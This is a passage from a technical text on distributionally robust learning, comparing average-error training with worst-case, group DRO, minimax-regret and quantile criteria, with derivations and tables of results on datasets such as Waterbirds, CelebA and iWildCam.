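Let $p$ be a classifier's error rate on the training distribution. Every case has a loss of 0 or 1, so the worst distribution in the ball simply moves probability from the cases that the classifier gets right to those that it gets wrong. Spreading the change evenly within each of these two sets uses up the least divergence. The worst-case error $q$ therefore depends on $p$ alone, and it makes no difference which cases are wrong. With the squared divergence from the previous section, raising the error rate from $p$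 to $q$ takes a divergence of $(q-p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. Setting this equal to the permitted $\rho$ gives

$$q=p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

This worst-case error increases with the average error $p$ until it reaches 1 at $p=1/(1+\rho)$, and stays at 1 for larger $p$. With $\rho=0.5$, an average error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 31%, and 20% becomes 48%. The classifier with the smallest average error therefore also has the smallest worst-case error, so a developer who tunes a training setting by the worst case over the ball chooses the same setting as one who tunes it by average error.

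Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a shorter proof that the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases also depends only on the error rate $p$. Mistakes fill that fraction first, so the loss is $\min\{1, p/\alpha\}$.

Neural networks train on smooth substitutes for the zero–one loss, and with these losses worst-case training can change the model. Hu and colleagues showed that any model where the gradient of the worst-case objective is zero also has zero gradient under ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily and so makes the model more sensitive to outliers. When they trained linear classifiers, the ball method had a higher average error than ERM on all eight datasets, for example 30.8% against 25.2% on satellite images. Their own theorem implies that its worst-case classification error over the ball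 was no lower than ERM's.

The equivalence no longer holds when losses vary in size. Under squared loss, two models with the same average loss can have very different worst cases, because one may spread its errors evenly while the other concentrates them. The equivalence also weakens once the worst-case error reaches 1. If $\alpha$ is 10%, every classifier with an error rate of 10% or more has a tail loss of 1, so the criterion can't distinguish a mediocre classifier from a useless one.

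Randomised classifiers are also an exception. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of them correct on every case. Each classifier alone has a loss of 1 on its worst tenth of cases. Picking one at random for each prediction leaves the average error at 10% but cuts the expected loss on the worst tenth to 0.2, because no case has more than a one-in-five chance of a mistake.

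For the minimax side, the most important exception is known groups. The proof lets the worst distribution reweight each case separately. If whole groups must gain or lose weight together, a group's correct predictions come along with its mistakes, and it does matter where the mistakes are. For moderate $\rho$, Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case error under this restriction is

$$R+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2},$$

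where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$, $R_g$ its error and $R$ the average error. Take two groups with shares of 90% and 10%. One classifier has an error of 0.10 in both, and the other has 0.02 in the large group and 0.62 in the small one. With $\rho=0.5$ the results are as follows.

| Errors in the two groups | Average error | Worst case, single cases reweighted | Worst case, groups reweighted |
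|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 and 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The second classifier is better on average and over the ball, but much worse if the groups' shares change. Hu and colleagues found a difference of this kind on census income data, with people grouped by the correct answer. ERM had an average error of 15.3% and a worst-case error over group shares of 30.4%. Training to minimise that worst case raised the average error to 18.7% and lowered the worst-case error to 19.1%. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against using divergence balls for classification when nobody can name any groups, but not against group DRO.

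### New domains and the strength of regularisation

A related result concerns domains that the model has not yet met. Suppose that $n$ training domains, with $m$ examples each, are a random sample from a population of domains, and that future domains come from the same population. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, assume covariate shift, which means that the inputs vary between domains while the relation between input and label stays the same. For typical classes of models, they prove that ERM's expected error on a new domain exceeds that of the best model in the class by an amount of order

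$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term reflects random variation in the examples, and the second reflects random variation in the choice of domains. Going from 10 domains of 1,000 examples each to 100 domains of 100 examples each leaves the first term at 0.01 but reduces the second from 0.32 to 0.10. Gouk and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate on the hardest problems of this kind, though a method that exploits special knowledge of a problem might still beat ERM by a wide margin. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that specialised methods narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new domains, but that ERM was more accurate on new domains in most problems.

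The bound behind this result is the training error plus terms for the complexity of the models. Regularisation, for instance a penalty on large weights, reduces complexity but tends to raise the training error, and some strength of it minimises the sum. The original 2022 version of the paper extended the bound to the worst case, a step that the 2024 revision leaves out. Its main ingredient is that, for losses between 0 and 1, the variance of the error across domains is at most the average error $\bar R$, because the square of a number between 0 and 1 is no larger than the number. Combined with a standard inequality for the largest of $k$ independent draws, this gives

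$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le k}R_j(f)\Big]\le \bar R(f)+\frac{k-1}{\sqrt{2k-1}}\sqrt{\bar R(f)},$$

where $R_1,\dots,R_k$ are the errors on $k$ new domains. The right side increases with $\bar R$. If we replace $\bar R$ by its own upper bound, the strength of regularisation that minimises the bound on the average also minimises the bound on the worst case. Experiments with linear classifiers on six image benchmarks agreed with this. The best strength for the worst held-out domain was close to the best strength for the average one.

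But the errors themselves may not share a minimiser, even though their bounds do. Dwork and colleagues compare a model with an error of 0.3 in every domain to one with errors of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the other half. ERM picks the second, whose average error is 0.25. For four new domains, the formula above bounds the expected largest error at 0.92 for the first model and 0.82 for the second. The true values are 0.30 and 0.47, so the bound ranks the models in the wrong order. The shared-minimiser result also compares only strengths of regularisation, so it does not imply that ERM and group DRO produce the same model at the same strength.

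Minimax training also has a guarantee under the same sampling assumption. Dwork and colleagues minimise the largest error over $n$ sampled domains, without requiring covariate shift. If some model in the class stays comfortably below an error threshold in every domain, the share of new domains in which the trained model exceeds the threshold falls roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ measures how freely the models can succeed in some domains while failing in others. This limits the error in nearly every domain, which a low average error doesn't do.

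A low average error does protect every domain when the domains overlap enough. If no case is more than three times as likely in one domain as in another, the error in any domain is at most three times the average, so an average of 2% rules out anything above 6%. Gouk and colleagues also study overlapping domains and find that, with a suitable class of models, enough data from a single domain can suffice. None of these guarantees, whether for average or worst-case error, covers a domain from outside the population, such as a new type of scanner.

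### Training on the average and checking every group

One compromise is to train on the average error, measure each group's error on fresh data, and release the model only if every group's error is below some limit. This keeps noisy estimates of the worst group's error out of training. Hu and colleagues propose using their formula for reweighted groups in such evaluations because it combines the average error with the spread between groups.

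Small groups remain hard to check against an error limit. Suppose the limit is 25% and a group has 50 test cases. A group with a true error of 20% will fail the check about 19% of the time, and one with a true error of 30% will pass about 22% of the time. With 100 such groups, all at a true error of 20%, we would expect about 19 false alarms. Measuring an error near 20% to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 cases, so measuring it for each of 100 groups takes 150,000, while measuring only the average takes 1,500. Some evaluators drop the smallest groups, but Lum and colleagues object that this may exclude people who are already marginalised.

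Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias caused by wrong group labels. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated noisy measurements of group membership and found that larger samples reduced sampling error but left the bias unchanged. Sampling error was still the bigger problem in most scenarios, especially for groups that made up less than 1% of the sample. A check across groups also covers only the groups that someone thought to include.

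Finally, checking a model against a limit doesn't produce a better model if it fails. The ERM model for the census data would fail a 20% limit on worst-case error over group shares, and the developer would then have to collect more data or train differently, perhaps by balancing the groups. A single limit for all groups doesn't help with that choice, because it doesn't show whether the model fits a failing group worse than another model would or whether no model could do better there.

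## The case for minimising regret or a high quantile

A group's loss can be high because the model neglects the group or just because the outcome there is hard to predict. Minimising the worst case can give an unpredictable group the weight that a neglected group needs, which is a problem even for people who favour the method, because they want to help neglected groups. People who prefer to minimise the average object that it also raises the other groups' errors for very little in return.

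### A noisy domain

We can see the problem by changing one thing in the two-domain example. The labels in A are still all 0, but those in B now scatter around 1 with a variance of 1. The expected squared loss of a constant is its squared distance from the mean label plus the variance of the labels, so

$$R_A(c)=c^2,\qquad R_B(c)=(1-c)^2+1.$$

No constant prediction $c$ has a loss below 1 in B. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $c=1$, where both equal 1, so the minimax rule predicts 1 for every case, even though 90% of cases have the label 0.

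| What the rule minimises | Constant c | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Largest loss (minimax) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest regret | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 |

The noise adds the same amount to every constant's loss in B, so it doesn't change which constant is best for any given mixture of A and B, and ERM still picks 0.1. But the minimax choice moves from 0.5 to 1. The average loss at 1 is lower than at 0.5 only if B makes up more than 75% of the cases. Milder noise, with a variance $v$ between 0 and 1, moves the minimax constant to $(1+v)/2$.

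A defender of minimax can reply that a constant of 0.5 gives people in B a loss of 1.25 instead of 1, and that they won't be comforted to hear that much of it is unavoidable. That position is consistent, but here it adds 0.75 to the loss in A to take 0.25 off the loss in B, and many people who worry about neglected groups would not want that trade.

### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to subtract the unavoidable part. The regret of a model $f$ on domain $e$ is

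$$\mathrm{Regret}_e(f)=R_e(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}R_e(f'),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of candidate models. Minimax regret chooses the model whose largest regret is smallest. In the example the best achievable losses are 0 in A and 1 in B, so the regrets are $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, exactly the losses from before the noise came in. The choice is again 0.5. As with minimax loss, the result is also the best model for one particular mixture, here half A and half B.

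Agarwal and Zhang give a similar example with only two candidates. One domain always produces the value 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1. In these domains, the candidate 0.3 has losses of 0.04 and 0.29 respectively, and the candidate 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO selects 0.6 because its larger loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 raises the loss by 0.21 in the predictable domain and lowers it by only 0.03 in the noisy one. The largest regret is therefore 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3, so minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

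Their guarantee has the same form as an ordinary generalisation bound. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the developer has $n$ training examples, and that no case is more than $\beta$ times as likely under any distribution in the set as in training. Then, with high probability, the model's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most order $\beta/\sqrt n$. Under squared loss, if the class contains all averages of its members and one member has almost no regret under every distribution in the set, the gap shrinks to order $\beta/n$. For $\beta=2$ and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the gap falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. They also prove that DRO cannot in general approach the smallest worst-case loss at the faster rate. Regret allows the faster rate because much of the sample-to-sample fluctuation in one model's loss cancels when one subtracts another model's loss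 on the same cases.

Minimax regret can also give a tighter guarantee for a low-noise domain. If two domains have the same mean but variances of 0.01 and 0.25, minimax regret limits the loss in the first to 0.01 plus estimation error, while the corresponding DRO guarantee only limits it to 0.25 plus the same error.

Regret can also choose badly, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a case of their own. Three models have these losses:

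| Model | Loss in domain 1 | Loss in domain 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects the second model and DRO selects the third. The third is worse than the second by 0.01 in domain 1 but better by 0.50 in domain 2, so most people would prefer it, as Agarwal and Zhang say. Nobody would deploy the first model, but its perfect score in domain 1, which could easily come from overfitting, makes the other two look equally deficient there. Unlike raw loss, regret therefore depends on models that are not serious candidates.

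The two criteria select the same predictor if every domain has the same best achievable loss, because regret then subtracts the same number everywhere. Michaeli, Eldar and Sapiro (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Single- and Multi-Domain Regression with Multi-Domain Training*, found a less obvious case. They predict a quantity, such as a person's age, from two types of input, such as a voice recording and a photograph, and call each type a domain. The labelled recordings and the labelled photographs come from different people, and the only examples that pair a recording with a photograph have no labels. Many joint distributions fit such data, so they look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error over all of them. This is the best predictor that adds a function of the recording to a function of the photograph, and it also has the smallest worst-case regret.

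A symmetry argument explains why. The true value can be written as the prediction $s$ of this best sum plus a remainder $z$. For every distribution that fits the data, another in which the value is $s-z$ fits equally well. Any correction to $s$ that reduces error or regret under one distribution increases it by at least as much under the other. The two criteria stop agreeing when only the recording is available in use. For that case, Michaeli and colleagues find a simple formula for the minimax-regret predictor but leave the minimax-error predictor as an open problem. The formula averages the two-input prediction over the photographs that tend to accompany such a recording.

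### Estimating the best achievable loss

Calculating regret requires the best achievable loss in each domain, which is unknown. Agarwal and Zhang estimate it by first training a separate model for each distribution in the set. Their algorithm then resembles group DRO with regrets in place of losses, except that it retrains the model completely after each change to the weights on the distributions. To make the optimisation error as small as the statistical error, their analysis allows for about $n^2$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would require about a million complete training runs.

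*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids the retraining. Excess risk is another name for regret. The method trains one extra model per domain alongside the shared one. Each round, it draws one example from every domain and compares the shared model's loss on it with the loss of that domain's own model. It uses the differences to update the domain weights, then updates every model by a small step. Early on, the domain models are still poor, so the differences understate the regret. This bias shrinks fast enough that, for convex losses, the error after $t$ rounds falls as $1/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors. On census income data from 48,842 people in six groups, the method reduced the largest regret to 0.03 in 20 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for Agarwal and Zhang's procedure.

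They also compared the models that the two criteria produce. In a simulation with six distributions, random errors affected 5% of the labels in the first and 30% in the last. Group DRO had the lower loss on the two noisiest distributions, and minimax regret had the lower loss on the other four. On the census data, group DRO did slightly better in the three groups with high losses. These results are unsurprising and don't settle which criterion is preferable, but the simulation shows that noise alone can determine which distributions group DRO gives the most weight.

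Small domains cause problems here too, because the smallest one limits the accuracy of all the procedure's estimates. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore add a weight for each domain that lets its regret fall at about $1/\sqrt{n_e}$, where $n_e$ is the number of examples in that domain, until it nears the level set by conflicts between the domains. In their census experiment, the training groups ranged from 364 to 26,656 people. Ignoring constants, $1/\sqrt{n_e}$ is about 0.05 for the smallest group and 0.006 for the largest.

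In the example with domains A and B, suppose the developer underestimates the best achievable loss in B as 0.6, perhaps because the reference model overfitted a handful of cases. The remaining 0.4 of noise then stays in the objective, and the choice moves from 0.5 to 0.7. If a badly trained reference model instead leads to an estimate of 1.4, the choice moves to 0.3, because the regret in B looks smaller than it is. A weak reference model for a group can therefore hide that the group is being neglected. This is a serious objection, since the groups with the weakest references are usually the small ones that the method should protect.

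When there are too many domains to train a separate model for each, Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest measuring every domain against one shared reference, possibly the model with the lowest average loss. DoReMi, a method for weighting the text sources of a language model, also uses a single reference. But if the reference is the best average model in the same class, exactly minimising the largest excess loss returns that reference. No model in the class can beat it in every domain, as that would lower the average, so the largest excess loss is never below 0, and the reference itself achieves 0. In the noisy example, measuring against $c=0.1$ returns 0.1, and measuring against the best constant for equal shares of A and B returns 0.5. The procedure can return a different model only if the reference comes from a different class, such as a smaller model, or falls short of the best average.

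### Choosing training levels by regret

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has used regret for some years. A developer can often generate as many training levels as needed, such as mazes with different walls, and must choose which ones to train on. The simplest method, domain randomisation, draws them at random. If an adversary instead looks for levels where the agent earns least, it tends to find mazes with no way out. These are the extreme case of a noisy domain. No policy can do better than any other on them, so their regret is zero and an adversary that maximises regret avoids them. In theory, when neither the agent nor the adversary can improve any further, the agent minimises its largest regret over all levels.

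*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a wrong goal that happened to coincide with the intended one. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which lies in the corner in 99% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses only 1% of the average reward, but its regret in the remaining levels is the full reward, so a minimax-regret criterion would reject it. Maximising the worst-case reward might not, because a single unsolvable level makes the worst-case reward zero for every agent. The paper argues more generally that maximising worst-case reward leaves room for goal misgeneralisation and that only minimax regret can exclude it under every possible shift in the levels.

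The practical weakness is again the reference, because regret on a level requires the best possible return on it, which is unknown in all but simple tasks. Existing methods use substitutes. One is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus the return its value estimate predicts. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two such scores in a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings, using 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. The score based on the highest return rose slightly with the success rate and was unrelated to how much the agent could still learn from a level. The other score was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but so noisy that levels it had already mastered often ranked high. Much of the training therefore went to levels from which the agent had little left to learn. Rutherford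 and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the value estimates, because the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

In the version with several robots, the leading regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels. Rutherford and colleagues then tried a simpler score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent solves a level. The score is 0.25 for a level solved half the time, about 0.05 for one solved 95% of the time, and 0 for one solved always or never. By default, they test the agent on 5,000 random levels and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. On the agents' worst levels, this method did better than training on random levels and the regret-based methods in three settings, including the version with one robot. It also did better with several robots, but those tests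 used hand-designed levels and a random sample of 100 instead of the agents' worst levels.

Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every one. They then picked out the worst few per cent for each agent and ran it on those again. The second run is needed because a level can look bad through bad luck, which makes the selected levels seem worse than they are. The same bias affects the worst of many small groups. With one robot, all methods had similar average success over the whole sample, and the gains appeared on the worst levels.

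One result in *No Regrets* supports regret as a criterion. When Rutherford and colleagues allowed only solvable levels, so that each level's failure rate was its true regret, training with that score did about as well as with $p(1-p)$. The same score did badly once they included unsolvable levels, because it ranked them highest. The evidence therefore counts more against the approximations to regret than against regret itself, though the distinction may matter little to a developer who can't tell which levels are solvable. The formal results on goal misgeneralisation are also about regret, so they don't apply to a score that doesn't track it.

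### A high quantile across domains

Another way to soften the worst case is to stop insisting on every domain. Suppose that domains, such as hospitals, are random draws from a population of domains. A model's error $R_e(f)$ then varies from draw to draw, and its $\alpha$-quantile is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\Pr_e\{R_e(f)\le t\}\ge\alpha.$$

Quantile risk minimisation minimises this quantile, which gives the lowest error level that a model can stay within in a share $\alpha$ of domains. At $\alpha=1$ the quantile is the worst-case error, ignoring domains with zero probability. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is the median error, which can differ from the average if the errors are skewed.

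Conditional value-at-risk over domains, the average error in the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of them, is closely related to the quantile. It moves from the overall average at $\alpha=0$ to the maximum as $\alpha$ approaches 1. It can disagree with the quantile about which model is better, for example when one model has an error of 0.10 in 19 of 20 hospitals and 0.60 in the last, and another has an error of 0.25 in all 20.

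| Criterion | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9-quantile | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Largest error | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Minimising the quantile selects the uneven model, and would still do so if its error in the last hospital were 1. This is useful if that error is only noise, which no model could reduce, but harmful if a better model could reduce it. A quantile of the raw error can't distinguish the two cases, so it deals with noise only when the noisy domains are rare enough to fall outside the share $\alpha$. One could take a quantile of the regret instead, but that requires a reference for every domain.

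To train with this criterion, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* measures the loss in each training domain, places a small bell curve on each value, adds the curves up, and minimises the $\alpha$-quantile of the result. A simpler variant fits one normal curve, with mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$, and minimises

$$\bar R+z_\alpha s.$$

The multiplier $z_\alpha$ is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Minimising a very high quantile can therefore raise the loss in every training domain to make the losses more equal, which minimising the largest training loss would not do.

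This difference matters in a test with coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicts the answer in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training domains, but in only 10% in the test domain. Shape predicts it in 75% of cases in all three. Group DRO reached 29.0% accuracy in the test domain, hardly more than ERM's 27.9%, because relying on colour gives a lower loss than relying on shape in both training domains. Quantile training reached 71.4% when it followed a period of ordinary training, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits. Without that period, it reached only 53.4%.

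The more natural test is iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs in which each camera is a domain. The models were trained to recognise animals in photographs from 243 cameras and tested on photographs from 48 others.

| Training method | Mean loss | Median | 0.9-quantile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
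| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 0.9-quantile gave the lowest 0.9-quantile, and training for the 0.99-quantile gave the lowest maximum. The mean also fell, which the theory does not predict. The new cameras may differ systematically from the old ones, or 48 cameras may be too few for a reliable comparison. The effect of $\alpha$ was also uneven. With $\alpha=0.75$, the maximum was 5.45, worse than ERM's. On a second dataset, of molecules in more than 40,000 small domains, ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for $\alpha=0.99$, but its largest loss was 16.04 against 7.16. The average domain had fewer than four molecules, so the largest loss probably reflects a few odd molecules more than a difficult domain.

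$\alpha$ is appealing because a user can choose it without knowing any machine learning. A health service could collect data from 100 randomly chosen hospitals, decide that the model should keep to its stated error in 95% of hospitals, and train with $\alpha=0.95$. But $\alpha$ has this meaning only if the training domains are a random sample of those met in use and there are many of them. The chance that $m$ sampled domains all lie at or below a fixed model's true $\alpha$-quantile is about $\alpha^m$. With four domains and $\alpha=0.9$ that is 66%, so the data usually contain no example of the tail, and the estimated quantile depends on the width of the bell curves. Bringing this chance below 5% takes 29 domains for the 0.9-quantile and 299 for the 0.99-quantile. Many benchmarks have four to six domains, so $\alpha$ still makes training on them more or less cautious, but one can't read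 it as a probability.

### Sufficiently diverse distributions

If there are no domains to sample, one can instead limit how concentrated the distribution met in use may be. This is the approach of Loukas and colleagues, whose requirement of low error under every sufficiently diverse distribution has a single parameter. Let $H(q)$ be the entropy of a distribution $q$ over the inputs of interest and $u$ the uniform distribution over them. The risk is

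$$r_{\mathrm{dd}}(f;\gamma)=\max_{q:\,H(q)\ge H(u)-\gamma}\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[\ell(f(x),f^*(x))\big].$$

At $\gamma=0$ only the uniform distribution qualifies, so the risk is the average error over the whole input space. As $\gamma$ grows, the risk approaches the error at the worst point. A distribution spread evenly over a fraction $e^{-\gamma}$ of the space lies exactly at the limit, so a developer who expects use to be spread evenly over at least a tenth of the space would set $\gamma$ to 2.3.

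For the zero–one loss, Loukas and colleagues bound this risk in terms of the error rate $r$ under the uniform distribution:

$$r_{\mathrm{dd}}(f;\gamma)\le\min\left\{\frac{\gamma+\ln 2}{-\ln r},\; r+\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2}}\right\}.$$

The exact value is not hard to compute either, because the worst distribution simply moves probability onto the mistakes. For a model that is wrong on 1% of the space:

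| γ | Fraction of the space if spread evenly | Risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.69 | a half | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 2.30 | a tenth | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 4.61 | a hundredth | 1.00 | above 1 |

The bound is close to the risk here, but the risk itself can be high. Once $r$ reaches $e^{-\gamma}$, some permitted distribution consists entirely of inputs the model gets wrong. A model that is 99% accurate across the space can still be wrong in nearly two thirds of cases if its use may be as concentrated as a tenth of the space.

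The permitted distributions form a divergence ball around the uniform distribution, so by the result of Hu and colleagues, the classifier with the lowest error on uniformly distributed inputs minimises this risk for every $\gamma$. Hence $\gamma$ matters for judging a guarantee but not for training. Training does depend on how the inputs are represented, because pixels and the features computed by a network give different uniform distributions over the same photographs.

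Real data are never uniform, so Loukas and colleagues estimate the density of the training data and give more weight to examples in sparse regions, up to a cap. On iWildCam, this raised the F1 score averaged over species, which counts rare animals as much as common ones, from 31.0 for ERM to 31.5 at cameras not seen in training. Versions with a tuned density estimate reached up to 35.5, while group DRO scored 23.9. Reweighting made no clear difference when predicting wealth from satellite images of new countries. On the coloured digits, it raised accuracy in the reversed-colour domain from 10.0% to 37.0% at best, still below the 50% expected from random guessing, and only when combined with a rule that kept the network close to its initial weights. On some other datasets, the density estimate was too poor for the method to help.

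## Whether worst-group training changes what a large network learns

Giving a group more weight changes a model only if the model has to trade that group's errors against another group's. Many neural networks don't face this trade-off because they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples, and can usually fit every example they train on. The training loss is then about zero in every group, so the network is optimal under both the average and the worst-group criteria. Group DRO then has no further effect, because equal losses leave its group weights unchanged and the gradients vanish whatever the weights are.

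A large network that fits its training data perfectly can still do far worse on new cases from one group than from another. A worst-group method can help only by changing which of the many perfectly fitting models training arrives at, or by preventing a perfect fit.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem in 2019 on three datasets. Each has a spurious correlation, meaning that an attribute usually accompanies the correct answer but doesn't determine it. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted photographs of the birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs described earlier, also has four groups,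 of which blond men are the smallest. MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs mentioned earlier, has 206,175 pairs, and the network must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Splitting each of these three answers by whether the second sentence contains a negation gives six groups. The smallest has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation.

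Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with ERM or group DRO, using ResNet-50 for the pictures and the language model BERT for the sentences. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
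| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, every network reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was the same as ERM's on CelebA, less than a point higher on MultiNLI, and 17 points higher on Waterbirds. Despite the Waterbirds result, Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO without strong regularisation as no better than ERM.

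They then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by raising the usual penalty on large weights a thousandfold or more, or by stopping training early. Networks trained with ERM now made some mistakes on the training data, disproportionately in the small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The same regularisation therefore hurt the smallest groups under ERM but helped them under group DRO, because it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in each group, while the training objective determined which groups the remaining mistakes fell in.

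In the penalised group DRO model for Waterbirds, the gap was still 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Adding the surcharge $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ described earlier raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% with almost no loss of average accuracy. The best value of $C$ on Waterbirds was 2. At 4, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

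Sagawa and colleagues searched a wider range of settings and compared the best models. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points respectively. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size came close to group DRO on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, lower than ERM's.

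Whether group DRO is worth losing two points of average accuracy on CelebA depends on how often blond men appear in use. They make up 0.85% of the training pictures. If they are the worst group for both models, ERM is right on about 95.3% of the other pictures and group DRO on about 92.9%. Group DRO would then make fewer mistakes overall if blond men made up more than about 5.5% of the pictures, over six times their share in training.

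### Why the weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why fitting the training data perfectly can cancel the effect of weights. The results cover any method that gives each training example a fixed or changing weight and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss, including group DRO and ERM.

Take a linear model $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Up to a constant factor, each training step is

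$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Every step adds a multiple of each training input $x_i$ to the parameters. The weights $q_i$ change the size of these multiples but can't introduce new directions. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable from a given start fits all the examples, so every method that begins at that start and drives the training loss to zero must end at that point.

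Suppose a linear model is trained on two examples, the input $(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and the input $(0,1,1)$ with label −1. Any parameters of the form $(1+t,\,-1+t,\,-t)$ fit both. But training that starts from zero can only reach combinations $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)$, and a perfect fit requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and $\theta=(1,-1,0)$. Giving the first example nine times the weight of the second changes the path training takes, but it still ends at the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues trained on five pictures of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, and ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

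The result also extends to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Adding a weight penalty makes little difference unless it noticeably worsens the fit. If the penalised network still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, ignoring constants. This agrees with the CelebA results, where group DRO began to help only when regularisation prevented a perfect fit.

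For classification with the usual logistic loss, the parameters keep growing because making them larger always lowers the loss. In a linear model, their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The boundary depends only on where those examples lie, so positive weights again make no difference.

The theorems assume a linear or extremely wide model and unlimited training time, and real networks can deviate from their predictions. On Waterbirds, ERM and group DRO both fitted the training data perfectly with standard settings, yet their worst-group accuracies differed by 17 points. The theory can still guide the search for improvements. It implies that the final model depends on which examples are in the training set and on the starting weights, so removing examples or pretraining differently can change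 the model even when reweighting can't.

### Balancing the groups and retraining the last layer

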